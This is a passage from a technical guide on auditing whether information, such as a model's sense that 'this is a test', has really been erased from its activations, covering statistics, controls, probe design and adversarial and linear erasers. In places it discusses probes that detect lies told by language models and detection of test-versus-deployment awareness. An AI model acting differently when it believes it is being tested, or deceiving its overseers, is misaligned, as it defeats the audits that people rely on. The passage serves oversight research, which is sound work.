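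where $\alpha$ is the affected share and $e$ is how far an affected item's average score lies from an unaffected one's, in standard deviations of the unaffected scores. If the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the averages are 1 and 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so $e=1$. With $\alpha=0.05$, the auditor needs about 2,500 prompts. With 400, the test would detect this leakage only 26% of the time.

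Shihab and colleagues also found that the formula is unreliable when it recommends a small sample. In all nine settings that passed their validity checks, the recommended sample sizes missed their target. They fixed this by simulating the actual test, including its permutations and rounding. An auditor can do the same by planting leakage in a known share of prompts and counting how often the test finds it.

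The requirement of 2,500 prompts comes partly from using accuracy, which counts a lucky guess the same as a confident correct answer. A probe that reads the variable on 5% of prompts may well be most confident on those. In a set of 400 prompts, that is about 20, and the probability of getting all 20 right by luck is about one in a million. The auditor can score the most confident predictions separately with little extra work, as long as they set the cut-off on the selection data, not the test data.

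*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* shows how much a verdict on erasure can depend on sample size. Besides training probes, it ran a permutation test of whether the edited activations were statistically independent of the target variable, on 20 separate samples of held-out tweets from DIAL-Mention. With the same eraser throughout, the test never rejected independence at 1,000 tweets per sample, but rejected it 4 times out of 20 at 2,000 tweets and 13 times at 5,000.

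### Showing that leakage is small

Failing to reject the hypothesis that accuracy is at chance does not show that leakage is small, as Singh stresses for compressed models. With few enough prompts, a test cannot reject that hypothesis even if leakage is large. To support the developer's claim, the auditor has to reject the hypothesis that leakage is at least as large as the margin.

Singh recommends an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests. In our example, one tests the hypothesis that the probe's true accuracy is 51% or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is 49% or less. Both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between 49% and 51%. If the auditor only cares about accuracy above chance, the upper test is enough. However, swapping the labels of a probe with 45% true accuracy gives a probe with 55% accuracy, so the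 lower test is worth having.

A score of exactly 50% on 400 prompts gives a 90% interval from 45.9% to 54.1%. This interval is consistent with the developer's claim but too wide to support a one-point margin. For results like this, the table shows the share of prompts on which the variable could be perfectly readable.

| Balanced test prompts | 95% interval around 50% | Readable share detected with 80% power | Readable share still possible after a score of 50% |
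|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ±4.9 points | 12.4% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 7.9% | 5.2% |
| 2,500 | ±2.0 points | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 2.5% | 1.6% |

For a margin of one point, the upper test needs about 15,500 prompts to have an 80% chance of passing when the true accuracy is 50%. Singh's planning formula uses the same constant, 2.486, for the pair of tests. At a true difference of zero, this gives each test an 80% chance of passing but only a 60% chance that both do, so an auditor who wants 80% for the pair should plan for about 21,400 prompts. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. A little leakage also increases the number of prompts needed. If the true accuracy is 50.5%, the upper test needs about 62,000, because the true accuracy is only half a point below the 51% limit.

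The decision rule should allow for an inconclusive result, where the interval includes both 50% and values beyond the margin. It should also allow for leakage that is real but tolerable. For example, a score of 50.4% on 100,000 prompts has a 90% interval from about 50.1% to 50.7%, so the auditor can report both that the variable leaks and that this probe's accuracy is under 51%.

These intervals describe one trained probe on one population of prompts. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, note that their intervals leave out the variation from refitting the probe. An auditor can measure that variation by retraining the probe on new samples and reporting every score. The choice of eraser also affects the result. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* tests each eraser strictly, against the best of three probe restarts, but reports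 the eraser with the best trade-off among five random seeds. That selection is lenient, so an audit should score the eraser that the developer will deploy.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes a statistical bound on the share of records that leak from a certified bound that holds for every permitted prompt. An equivalence test on sampled prompts can only provide the statistical bound.

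### The best of many layers

Auditors usually probe many layers and look at the highest score. Suppose 80 layers hold no information and the auditor tests each on 400 prompts. If the layers' errors were independent, the highest of the 80 accuracies would average about 56%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but it is still enough to make the auditor think information remains when it doesn't. To account for this, the auditor can pick the layer on selection data and test it once on new prompts. Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle the labels, repeat the whole sweep many times, and compare the highest accuracy on the real labels with the highest accuracy from each shuffled sweep.

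A claim of removal requires a different procedure. When every layer is close to chance, choosing one with the selection data is more or less random, and a layer that leaks slightly may go untested. If the claim covers all 80 layers, each of them has to pass the equivalence test. This needs no correction for multiple testing, because the claim fails if any layer fails, so extra layers only make it harder to pass by luck. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and its p-value is the largest of the individual ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* used one for a hypothesis with two parts. The test requires a large sample. If errors are independent, an 80% chance that all 80 layers pass the upper test at a one-point margin would take about 49,000 prompts.

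### Controls

The most basic positive control is to run the same probe, with the same training and number of prompts, on the unedited model. If it scores well there, the labels are usable, the auditor has recorded the right activations, and the probe can learn the variable in its original form. In the independence tests on DIAL-Mention, unedited BERT failed 20 times out of 20 even with 1,000 tweets, so the eraser's zero failures in 20 shows that the edit removed most of the dependence. But a probe that succeeds on the unedited model may still miss what the edit left behind, because the eraser may have turned a linear signal into a non-linear one, or a strong signal into a weak one.

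To check that the probe can detect leakage, the auditor can plant a signal of known strength in the edited activations, for example by shifting those for a chosen share of test prompts a small distance along a random direction. This only tests for linear leakage, so it is worth also planting a non-linear signal, such as the product of two bits.

Liang and colleagues show why this control is necessary. They studied probes meant to test whether a vision model's routing signals, such as the weights that direct information through the network, contain information about its errors that its outputs do not. They redrew the labels so that the routing signals added no such information. A neural-network probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations, because the software chose when to stop training by accuracy while the comparison used log loss. Choosing the stopping point by log loss removed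 the false detections. But when Liang and colleagues planted a signal of about 0.005 nats, the corrected comparison detected it in 0 of 20 runs in each of two settings. For a balanced yes/no variable, 0.005 nats is the information in a probe that is right 55% of the time. A different test, which compared the result with those from routing signals redrawn from an estimated distribution, detected the same signal in 11 of 20 runs in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other.

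The auditor should decide beforehand what a probe must do to pass. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) planted signals of 0, 0.005 and 0.010 nats, 20 times each. To pass, one of its probes had to show a gain reliably above zero at both positive strengths, recover at least a quarter of the stronger signal on average, and train without errors or warnings.

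A planted signal can also expose a weakness in the decision rule. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) look for signs that a model has seen a benchmark by comparing its accuracy on original and rewritten questions. When they planted a ten-point advantage, their rule flagged contamination in only 5% to 11% of audits. In another control, they trained four models on leaked questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two could detect only about 6 points of the gain.

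Shuffling the labels tests for the opposite error, where the procedure produces above-chance scores without any signal. The auditor assigns the labels at random, repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of layer and probe, and checks whether the scores stay above chance. The shuffle should move the labels of whole groups together. If each near-duplicate gets its own random label, the probe gains nothing from recognising a duplicate, and the shuffled scores won't reveal that duplicates inflated the real one. The number of shuffles sets the smallest possible p-value, which for 20 shuffles is 1/21, or about 0.048.

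Shuffling the labels does not rule out shortcuts such as prompt length, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the shortcut. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore also requires the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of items. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) combined several such checks. A probe had to beat 20 label shuffles and a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. It also had to score between 0.40 and 0.60 AUROC on the embedding of the last prompt token, where the model has not yet computed anything about the question. The study dropped one condition in which the probe scored 0.634 on that embedding.

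When testing for stored knowledge, the auditor also probes, where possible, a model that never had the information, ideally one retrained without the relevant data. Suppose guessing gives 25% on a set of biology questions, but a probe on the activations of a model that never learned the subject picks the right answer 35% of the time. The extra ten points probably come from the wording of the questions and their options. A score of 35% on the unlearned model is therefore not evidence that it retained the knowledge. If the unlearned model scores only 25%, it has lost something that the never-trained model has.

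## Choosing the probes and their training budget

An auditor needs a better probe if the current one misses a planted signal, or if it finds the planted signals but misses what the eraser left behind. The second failure is harder to notice. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports an example. One of the erasers it tested was a neural network with four hidden layers, trained in a single stage to remove gender from a language model's representations of short biographies. Neural-network probes trained on the resulting representations scored at chance, but a kernel classifier trained on the same representations was right about 80% of the time.

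Akbari and colleagues then compressed the representations to fewer dimensions and retrained the neural probes, which now did about as well as the kernel classifier. Compression cannot have added information about gender, because its output is computed from the representations. They concluded that the earlier failures were "primarily due to training difficulty rather than successful erasure". This points to optimisation as the relevant gap, of the three between a trained probe and the best decoder. Estimation may also have contributed, because a probe with fewer inputs has fewer weights to learn.

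Their own audit uses ten probes for every eraser. Three are neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units and different random seeds, and the other seven are kernel classifiers with different settings. They report the highest accuracy among the ten as the leakage. Luck inflates that maximum, as it does when an auditor takes the best of many layers, unless the auditor picks the probe on selection data and scores it on new prompts.

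### What each kind of probe can find

A linear probe is the natural first choice because it takes little compute to train and tests directly for the linearly readable information that a linear eraser is meant to remove. It misses non-linear signals, such as the product of two bits, and can also fail on variables that a model encodes linearly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points to superposition, where a model stores more variables than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For variables on sparse or overlapping directions, the paper suggests using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An auditor could train a linear probe on those features as well as on the raw activations.

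A kernel probe compares a new prompt's activations $h$ with the activations $h'$ of every training prompt and takes a weighted vote. The usual measure of similarity is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert h-h'\rVert^2)$, where $\gamma$ sets how quickly a training prompt's influence fades with distance. Akbari and colleagues used a support vector machine (SVM), which has a second parameter, $C$, that controls how heavily errors on the training data are penalised. They tried $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 10 and $C$ from 1 to 10. When both are large, the boundary can bend around individual training points, so a failure suggests that the two classes overlap.

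An RBF probe separates the four clusters easily, since every prompt is surrounded by others of its own kind. Its training problem is convex, so it needs no restarts. Its main drawback is memory, because the table of similarities grows with the square of the number of prompts. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* gives a size of about 1 GiB for 16,384 examples. The table for 100,000 examples would take about 37 GiB. With random Fourier features, which approximate the kernel using a fixed list of random cosine functions, memory grows only linearly.

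A nearest-neighbour probe (kNN) predicts the most common label among the $k$ closest training prompts. It needs no optimisation, but it weighs all directions equally, which can hide a signal confined to one of them. Suppose a prompt has 4,000 uncorrelated activations, each with a variance of 1, and test and deployment prompts differ on average by 4 units along a single direction. The best linear probe would be right 98% of the time. But the squared distance between two prompts of the same kind is about 8,000, give or take 180, and for prompts of different kinds it is on average only 16 more. RBF kernels depend on the same distances, so both methods are worth trying again after dimension reduction.

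A neural probe can learn which directions to ignore, and it can represent many nonlinear functions, such as products and thresholds. But the auditor has to choose its width, depth, learning rate and stopping point, and may still train it badly. Many older erasure studies used the default network in the software library scikit-learn, which has one hidden layer of 100 units. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* searched for the strongest probe and settled on five hidden layers of 128 units. Akbari and colleagues also tried networks with five hidden layers, as well as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, but the deeper networks and the forests both found less leakage than their usual mix of two-layer networks and kernel classifiers. Since five layers did not do best in both studies, auditors have reason to try several depths.

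*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* also compared three families of probe on the output of its own eraser. The table gives each family's accuracy in predicting the erased variable on the three text datasets.

| Probe | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | DIAL-Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Four-layer neural network, 3 restarts | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
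| RBF support vector machine, 7 settings | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, 2 settings | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

The crudest method found the most leakage on two of the datasets, and the neural network found the most on the third. The paper says that its main conclusions do not depend on using a neural probe, but on DIAL-Mention the neural network found 2.8 points of leakage and nearest neighbours found 7.2. An auditor with a tolerance of five points would pass the eraser using the neural network and fail it using nearest neighbours. *MANCE* rightly claims only that the information is no longer recoverable "by this probe".

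### A signal much smaller than the noise

Even a linear probe can fail because of how the auditor trains it. Suppose a model has two activations per prompt. The first is noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second is +0.001 for every test prompt and −0.001 for every deployment prompt, so a probe that uses only the second activation is always right. The auditor codes the classes as $y=\pm1$ and fits the weights by gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac12(y-w\cdot h)^2$, starting from zero.

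The ideal weight on the second activation is 1,000. Each step of gradient descent closes a fraction $\eta\times0.001^2$ of the remaining distance, where $\eta$ is the step size. The auditor cannot speed this up with a huge step size, because the weight on the first activation diverges if $\eta$ is above about 2. With $\eta=1$, each step closes one millionth of the remaining distance.

The probe gives weight to the noise much sooner. In a sample of 1,000 training prompts, the first activation will typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with the labels by chance, and gradient descent gives it a weight of about 0.03 in the first step. After 1,000 steps, the signal moves the probe's score by only 0.001, while the noise moves it by about 0.03. Accuracy on new prompts is therefore about 51% at that point, rising to 63% after 10,000 steps and over 99.9% after 100,000. Few auditors would train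 that long, since each step lowers the loss by about two parts in a million, which most early-stopping rules would treat as no progress.

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) derives a general rule for how fast a linear probe learns from the output of a linear encoder. Along each principal direction of the encoder, the probe's error is multiplied by $1-\eta\sigma^2$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is how strongly the encoder scales that direction. The largest $\sigma$ limits the step size and the smallest determines how long training takes, so the probe learns faster when the values of $\sigma$ are closer to equal.

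Standardising the inputs (dividing each activation by its standard deviation) solves the problem in this example. The second activation becomes ±1, and gradient descent finds it in one step. But this works only because the signal has its own activation. If the model stored the sum and difference of the two numbers instead, both activations would have a standard deviation of about 1, and standardising would change almost nothing. The auditor would then need whitening, which rotates the activations onto their principal directions before dividing by the standard deviations. Whitening also magnifies directions that contain only noise, so the auditor should train probes with and without it.

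Another option is to solve for the weights directly. A ridge probe minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, and the solution has a closed form that needs no step size. However, the penalty can hide a weak signal just as slow training does. In the example, the weight on the second activation is approximately

$$w_2=\frac{0.001}{0.001^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, this weight is 0.1 instead of 1,000, and the probe is back at chance. With $\lambda=10^{-9}$, the weight is 999. The auditor should therefore try penalties spread over many orders of magnitude, with the smallest close to zero, and do the same for weight decay in neural probes. Strong regularisation is still worth including because it helps when the signal is large and the training set is small.

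### Rounding errors

In *A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure*, Sharma and Khattar (2026) applied LEACE to the features that ResNet-18, an image network, computes for pairs of classes such as cats and dogs. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent separated the two classes with about 0.51 accuracy, where guessing gives 0.50. But a closed-form ridge solver reached 0.83 to 0.96 on the same features.

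The difference came from rounding. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits, so the eraser left a tiny trace of the direction it was removing. The trace was consistent from image to image, and the ridge solver could amplify it. When Sharma and Khattar used double precision, which keeps about sixteen digits, the ridge solver's score fell to about 0.508. It fell to about the same score in three formats coarser than single precision, apparently because the coarser rounding scrambled the trace. They changed the precision of the eraser and the solver together, so the experiment does not show which of the two mattered.

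They recommend fitting erasers in double precision and auditing them with a closed-form probe. The auditor should test the activations exactly as the deployed model produces them, but can convert them to double precision before fitting the probe, which loses no information. If the developer sends activations recomputed in another format, the remaining trace of the erased information may be missing from them. The model's existing layers seem very unlikely to rely on a trace this small, but anyone who can attach their own classifier to the model could exploit it.

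Even an eraser fitted in double precision showed the usual leakage on new data. In a separate test on held-out images, the closed-form probe scored 0.585 to 0.598.

### Where the size of the probe matters

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural probes for three auditing tasks to measure what auditors gain from more access, data and computing power. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could use, how many queries the auditor could make and how many parameters the probe had.

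The first task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035. Access to the model's hidden layers mattered more than probe size. Probes with access to one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with 100 transcripts, while probes without access to any averaged 0.90 with 3,000.

The second task was to detect whether a developer had secretly reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Probe size again made little difference, except that the smallest probes did badly. Size did matter in the third task, which was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differ between two groups. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. Some of the smallest probes in this task had layers only one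 or two units wide, which left them little chance of combining the many queries they received.

These results do not justify using a small probe to audit removal. Nobody had tried to remove the evidence of lying from the four language models, and a small probe can find a signal that is strong and easy to read. An eraser removes the most easily read part of the signal first, so a small probe could miss what remains. The results are more useful for the positive control. If a small probe fails on the unedited model, the cause is probably something other than its size.

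A probe can score near chance because of the examples it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained their probes on lies that models told when instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on lies of this kind but 0.67 on other kinds. In one setting, where a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the probes scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Adding more transcripts of the original kind tended to make performance on the other kinds slightly worse. Those two chance scores are weak evidence about whether the activations contain information about the new lies, because the probes were not trained on any examples of them. An auditor could run into the same problem by training a probe for "this is a test" on school mathematics benchmarks and testing it on simulated office tasks.

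Wrong labels also push scores towards chance. If a probe is right 80% of the time and a random 10% of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 74%. Errors in the training labels can lower it further, because they make the signal harder to learn.

For neural probes, the auditor also has to decide how many restarts to allow. Suppose a training run finds the signal 30% of the time, depending on its random starting weights. The chance that every run misses it is then 34% with three runs and 3% with ten. Restarts do not help if every run uses a bad learning rate, so it makes sense to spread them over several learning rates. It also makes sense to let some runs continue far beyond the point where the loss seems flat.

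### Can a probe be too powerful?

Researchers who use probes to study what a model has learned worry instead that a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model learned. If the activations still identify the input, a flexible probe with enough labelled data can learn almost any task from them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For comparison, they created a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

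A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A neural probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered real-task accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same kind of control.

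Control-task accuracy also depends on the activations, since a word's identity is easier to read from some layers than from others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the method for this reason after selectivity ranked its probes in the opposite order from its other tests.

Voita and Titov (2020) took a different approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In one version, the online code, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ labels without a probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, use it to compress the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at examples $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S$, the total length is

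$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A variable that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code.

On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on the random control task (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length (the number of bits needed to send the labels) was 302 kilobits for the control labels and only 173 for the real ones. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings, while ranking them by description length never did.

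In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that reads the answer from the activations, arguing that the two are no different in terms of information. Any probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the activations and the variable, so the best estimate comes from the best-performing probe, however complex it is.

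Powerful probes are the right test of a claim that a variable is no longer readable from the activations. If such a probe predicts "this is a test" on new prompts, the variable is still readable, however much computation the probe did itself. The usual advice to prefer small, selective probes would mislead someone auditing removal, because a probe with 10 hidden units is more likely than a larger one to miss information that an eraser left behind.

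The worry applies again when the claim is about knowledge stored in the weights. Suppose an auditor probes an unlearned model for the answers to biology questions, and paraphrases of the same questions appear in both the training and test sets. A powerful probe can memorise the answers from its training labels and repeat them on the paraphrases, even if the model never knew any biology. Grouping the data by fact before splitting it prevents this. To check that the grouping worked, the auditor can run a control task that assigns each fact a random answer. If the probe still beats chance on the test questions, the split has failed.

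Probe strength also matters for the weaker claim that a variable has become harder to recover. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports description length alongside accuracy for its eraser. Description length is useful for comparing erasers but can make leakage look small. Suppose a probe on 10,000 balanced prompts learns nothing from the first 5,000, then predicts the rest with 80% accuracy, using 0.72 bits per label. Encoding all the labels takes 8,600 bits, only 14% less than sending them without a probe, although anyone with 5,000 labelled prompts can now read the variable fairly well. As Voita and Titov note, the expected saving in bits can't exceed the mutual information, so description length, like accuracy, proves something only when it shows that the probe succeeded.

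### When to stop

A learning curve shows how a probe's held-out score changes with the amount of training data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plotted validation loss against the number of examples. They pointed out that mutual information and description length both depend on the size of the dataset, and proposed measuring how many examples a probe needs to reach a given loss. An auditor can then report how much data the probes were given, as in "no probe we tried reached 51% accuracy with 64,000 labelled prompts", instead of just "the probe failed".

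The curve matters because weak linear signals emerge slowly in high dimensions. Take $d$ uncorrelated, normally distributed activations with a variance of 1, and let the averages for tests and deployment be $\delta$ apart. A probe that uses the difference between the two sample averages, fitted on $n$ balanced prompts, has an accuracy of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta/2}{\sqrt{1+4d/(n\delta^2)}}\right).$$

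The table applies this to 4,000 activations and a signal that would allow 60% accuracy with unlimited data.

| Training prompts | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51.3% |
| 4,000 | 52.5% |
| 16,000 | 54.6% |
| 64,000 | 57.2% |
| 256,000 | 59.0% |

An auditor who trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on 400 almost certainly could not distinguish this probe from guessing. At the start of the curve, quadrupling the training data roughly doubles the probe's excess over 50%. So if the developer's claim has to hold to within one point of chance against someone with four times the auditor's labels, the auditor's own probes must stay within about half a point.

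To draw the curve, the auditor trains each probe on nested subsets of the data. Voita and Titov used eleven sizes, from 0.1% of the dataset up to all of it, roughly doubling each time, and the same training runs also give the description length. The auditor sets a maximum budget in advance and stops collecting data and training probes once all of the following hold:

1. For the last two doublings of the training data, every probe's accuracy stays within the margin, confidence interval included, and no probe's loss shows a steady improvement on a constant guess.
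2. Ten times as many training steps, further restarts and a wider range of penalties do not change this.
3. No large probe does clearly worse than a smaller one that it could imitate.
4. With a quarter of the training data, the same set of probes finds planted signals that would put accuracy just beyond the margin. At least one of these signals is linear and very small in scale, and at least one is non-linear.

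If probe accuracy is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is inconclusive, even if the latest score is within the margin around chance. If a large probe scores lower than a small one, the auditor should fix the large probe's training before buying more labels.

The fourth condition is needed because a curve can stay flat while a network is making progress, as happens when networks learn a parity, so two flat doublings do not rule out a jump at the third. By planting signals, the auditor can at least learn which kinds of hidden variable this budget would have found. A product of two activations is a reasonable minimum, and an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should plant something harder, such as a product of three or four.

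## Auditing representations that were edited to defeat a probe

Many removal methods train a probe to find the target variable, change the activations until the probe fails, and often repeat the process. A chance score from the same kind of probe is then partly a product of the method. Suppose a developer tries 20 edits, each of which leaves a probe with a true accuracy of 53%. The developer tests each edit on 1,000 prompts and keeps the one with the lowest score. If the sampling errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores would average almost exactly 50%, but the probe would average 53% on new prompts. Gradient descent against a probe selects in the same way, but over thousands of small steps instead of 20 candidates.

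### Adversarial training

Adversarial training removes a variable while the model learns its main task. An encoder $h$ turns an input $x$ into activations, and a classifier $c$ uses them to predict the task label $y$. An adversary $a$, which is simply a probe, uses the same activations to predict the target variable $z$. Training pursues two objectives at once:

$$\min_{a}\;L\big(a(h(x)),z\big),\qquad \min_{h,\,c}\;L\big(c(h(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,L\big(a(h(x)),z\big).$$

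The adversary's weights change to predict $z$ better. The encoder's weights change to help the classifier and to raise the adversary's loss, and $\lambda$ controls the strength of the second aim. Developers implement this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer leaves activations unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass. A single backward pass can therefore train the adversary to predict $z$ and the encoder to make that prediction harder.

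In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg tested this method on tweets. Their encoder, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word, learned to predict either the tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The adversary was trained to predict the author's gender or age, or a race label inferred mainly from dialect. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be 50% accurate. In the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy on race soon fell to about 50% and stayed there; it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

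They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its activations. It had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same training and development tweets, but it reached 56.0% accuracy. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. The other settings gave similar results, with the adversary always near 50%.

| Main task and target variable | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
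|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

With 10,000 development tweets, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so luck cannot explain these scores. Adversarial training removed more than half of the excess over 50% in the first row, but very little of it in the last two.

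One possible explanation is overfitting, where the encoder hides the variable only in the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training attackers on 90% of the encoder's training tweets and testing them on the other 10%. Overfitting would have put these attackers near 50%, but they scored between 58.1% and 64.3%.

A likelier explanation is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary was being trained. The attacker had no advantage in architecture or data, but it was trained after the encoder had stopped changing. As an adversary learns to read the activations, the encoder alters them to make the adversary's current weights fail. The adversary's score therefore measures how well one set of weights performs on activations designed to defeat it, and the best possible probe could do much better.

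If an activation is +1 for test prompts and −1 for deployment prompts, and the encoder swaps the signs, an adversary that was right every time is now wrong every time, although no information has been lost. The objective favours such a swap over real removal because the adversary's loss is higher when it is wrong than when it guesses. Its loss is 1 bit per prompt if it gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and 3.3 bits if it gives it 10%. In a real network, many changes like this happen at once, and the adversary's accuracy can hover around 50% as it adapts to some of them and lags behind on others.

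Elazar and Goldberg tried two ways to help the adversary keep up with changes in the encoder. They reinitialized the adversary's weights at regular intervals, and they trained it alone for a while before letting its gradients reach the encoder. Neither worked better than making the adversary stronger, perhaps because the encoder began changing again as soon as its training resumed.

Stronger adversaries helped in some settings but not in others. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8% on race and from 58.5% to 54.1% on gender. Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help with race in the sentiment task. For age, the attacker still scored 60.2% against an adversary with 5,000 units, slightly above its score with no adversary. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 stopped the sentiment classifier from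 learning anything, and using ten adversaries made the main task untrainable.

The results were worse when race and sentiment were correlated in the encoder's training data. In that case, the attacker scored 60.6% after ordinary adversarial training, between 63.8% and 69.4% with wider adversaries, and 58.6% with five adversaries. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a developer who used a larger adversary removed more information.

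The modest average accuracy also concealed that attackers could easily recover the information from some tweets. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment experiment with ten random seeds and trained an attacker each time. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 development tweets, compared with about 215 expected by chance, and their shared prediction was correct for 776 of them. These tweets tended to contain rarer words, which the encoder had probably seen too seldom during training for the adversary to have much effect on them.

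Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found the same kind of leakage in a network that predicts the age of mice from gene activity. Their adversary was trained to predict each sample's sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source dataset. To keep it strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. A logistic regression trained afterwards on the stored activations recovered a considerable part of the signal, even though the adversary's loss had still risen and levelled off, as if removal had succeeded. In most cases, the regression recovered less as they increased the weight on the adversary.

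Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes were correlated with age. Capacity is probably not the main reason, since the adversary was a neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and so had more capacity than logistic regression, which is a linear probe.

### Linear erasure

Linear erasers work on a model that has already finished training. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, repeats three steps:

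1. Train a linear probe, with weights $w$, to predict the variable.
2. Remove the component of every activation vector along $w$, so that $h$ becomes $h-w\,(w\cdot h)/\lVert w\rVert^2$. The probe now gives every prompt the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and go back to step 2 unless it scores at chance.

One pass of INLP is often not enough to bring a new linear probe to chance. Suppose test prompts average one unit higher than deployment prompts on one activation and the same on a second. Within each class, the two activations are normally distributed, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear probe uses $h_1-0.8h_2$ and is right 80% of the time. The second activation helps because it predicts some of the noise in the first. INLP removes the direction $(1,-0.8)$, but the averages differ along $(1,0)$, so part of the difference remains and a new probe still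 gets 59%. A second pass brings the probe to chance, but it removes the only remaining dimension and therefore all other information in the two activations.

LEACE avoids this waste by measuring along one direction and subtracting along another. It needs the overall average $\mu$, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the difference $\delta$ between the two class averages. For a variable with two values, the edit is

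$$h'=h-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction is the score of a linear probe, scaled so that its average differs by 1 between the classes. Subtracting that fraction of $\delta$ therefore makes the class averages equal in one step. An equivalent method is to whiten the activations, project out the direction that separates the whitened class averages, and undo the whitening. In the two-activation example, LEACE leaves the second activation unchanged and replaces the first with its best linear prediction from the second.

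INLP and LEACE are both designed to reduce a linear probe to chance accuracy. INLP repeats its edit until its own probe fails, and LEACE makes the class averages equal. An auditor who trains a linear probe on the fitting data and gets 50% has therefore only confirmed that the developer's software works. The score is no evidence about new prompts, or about nonlinear decoders, which neither method is designed to block.

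### When the probe reads the wrong features

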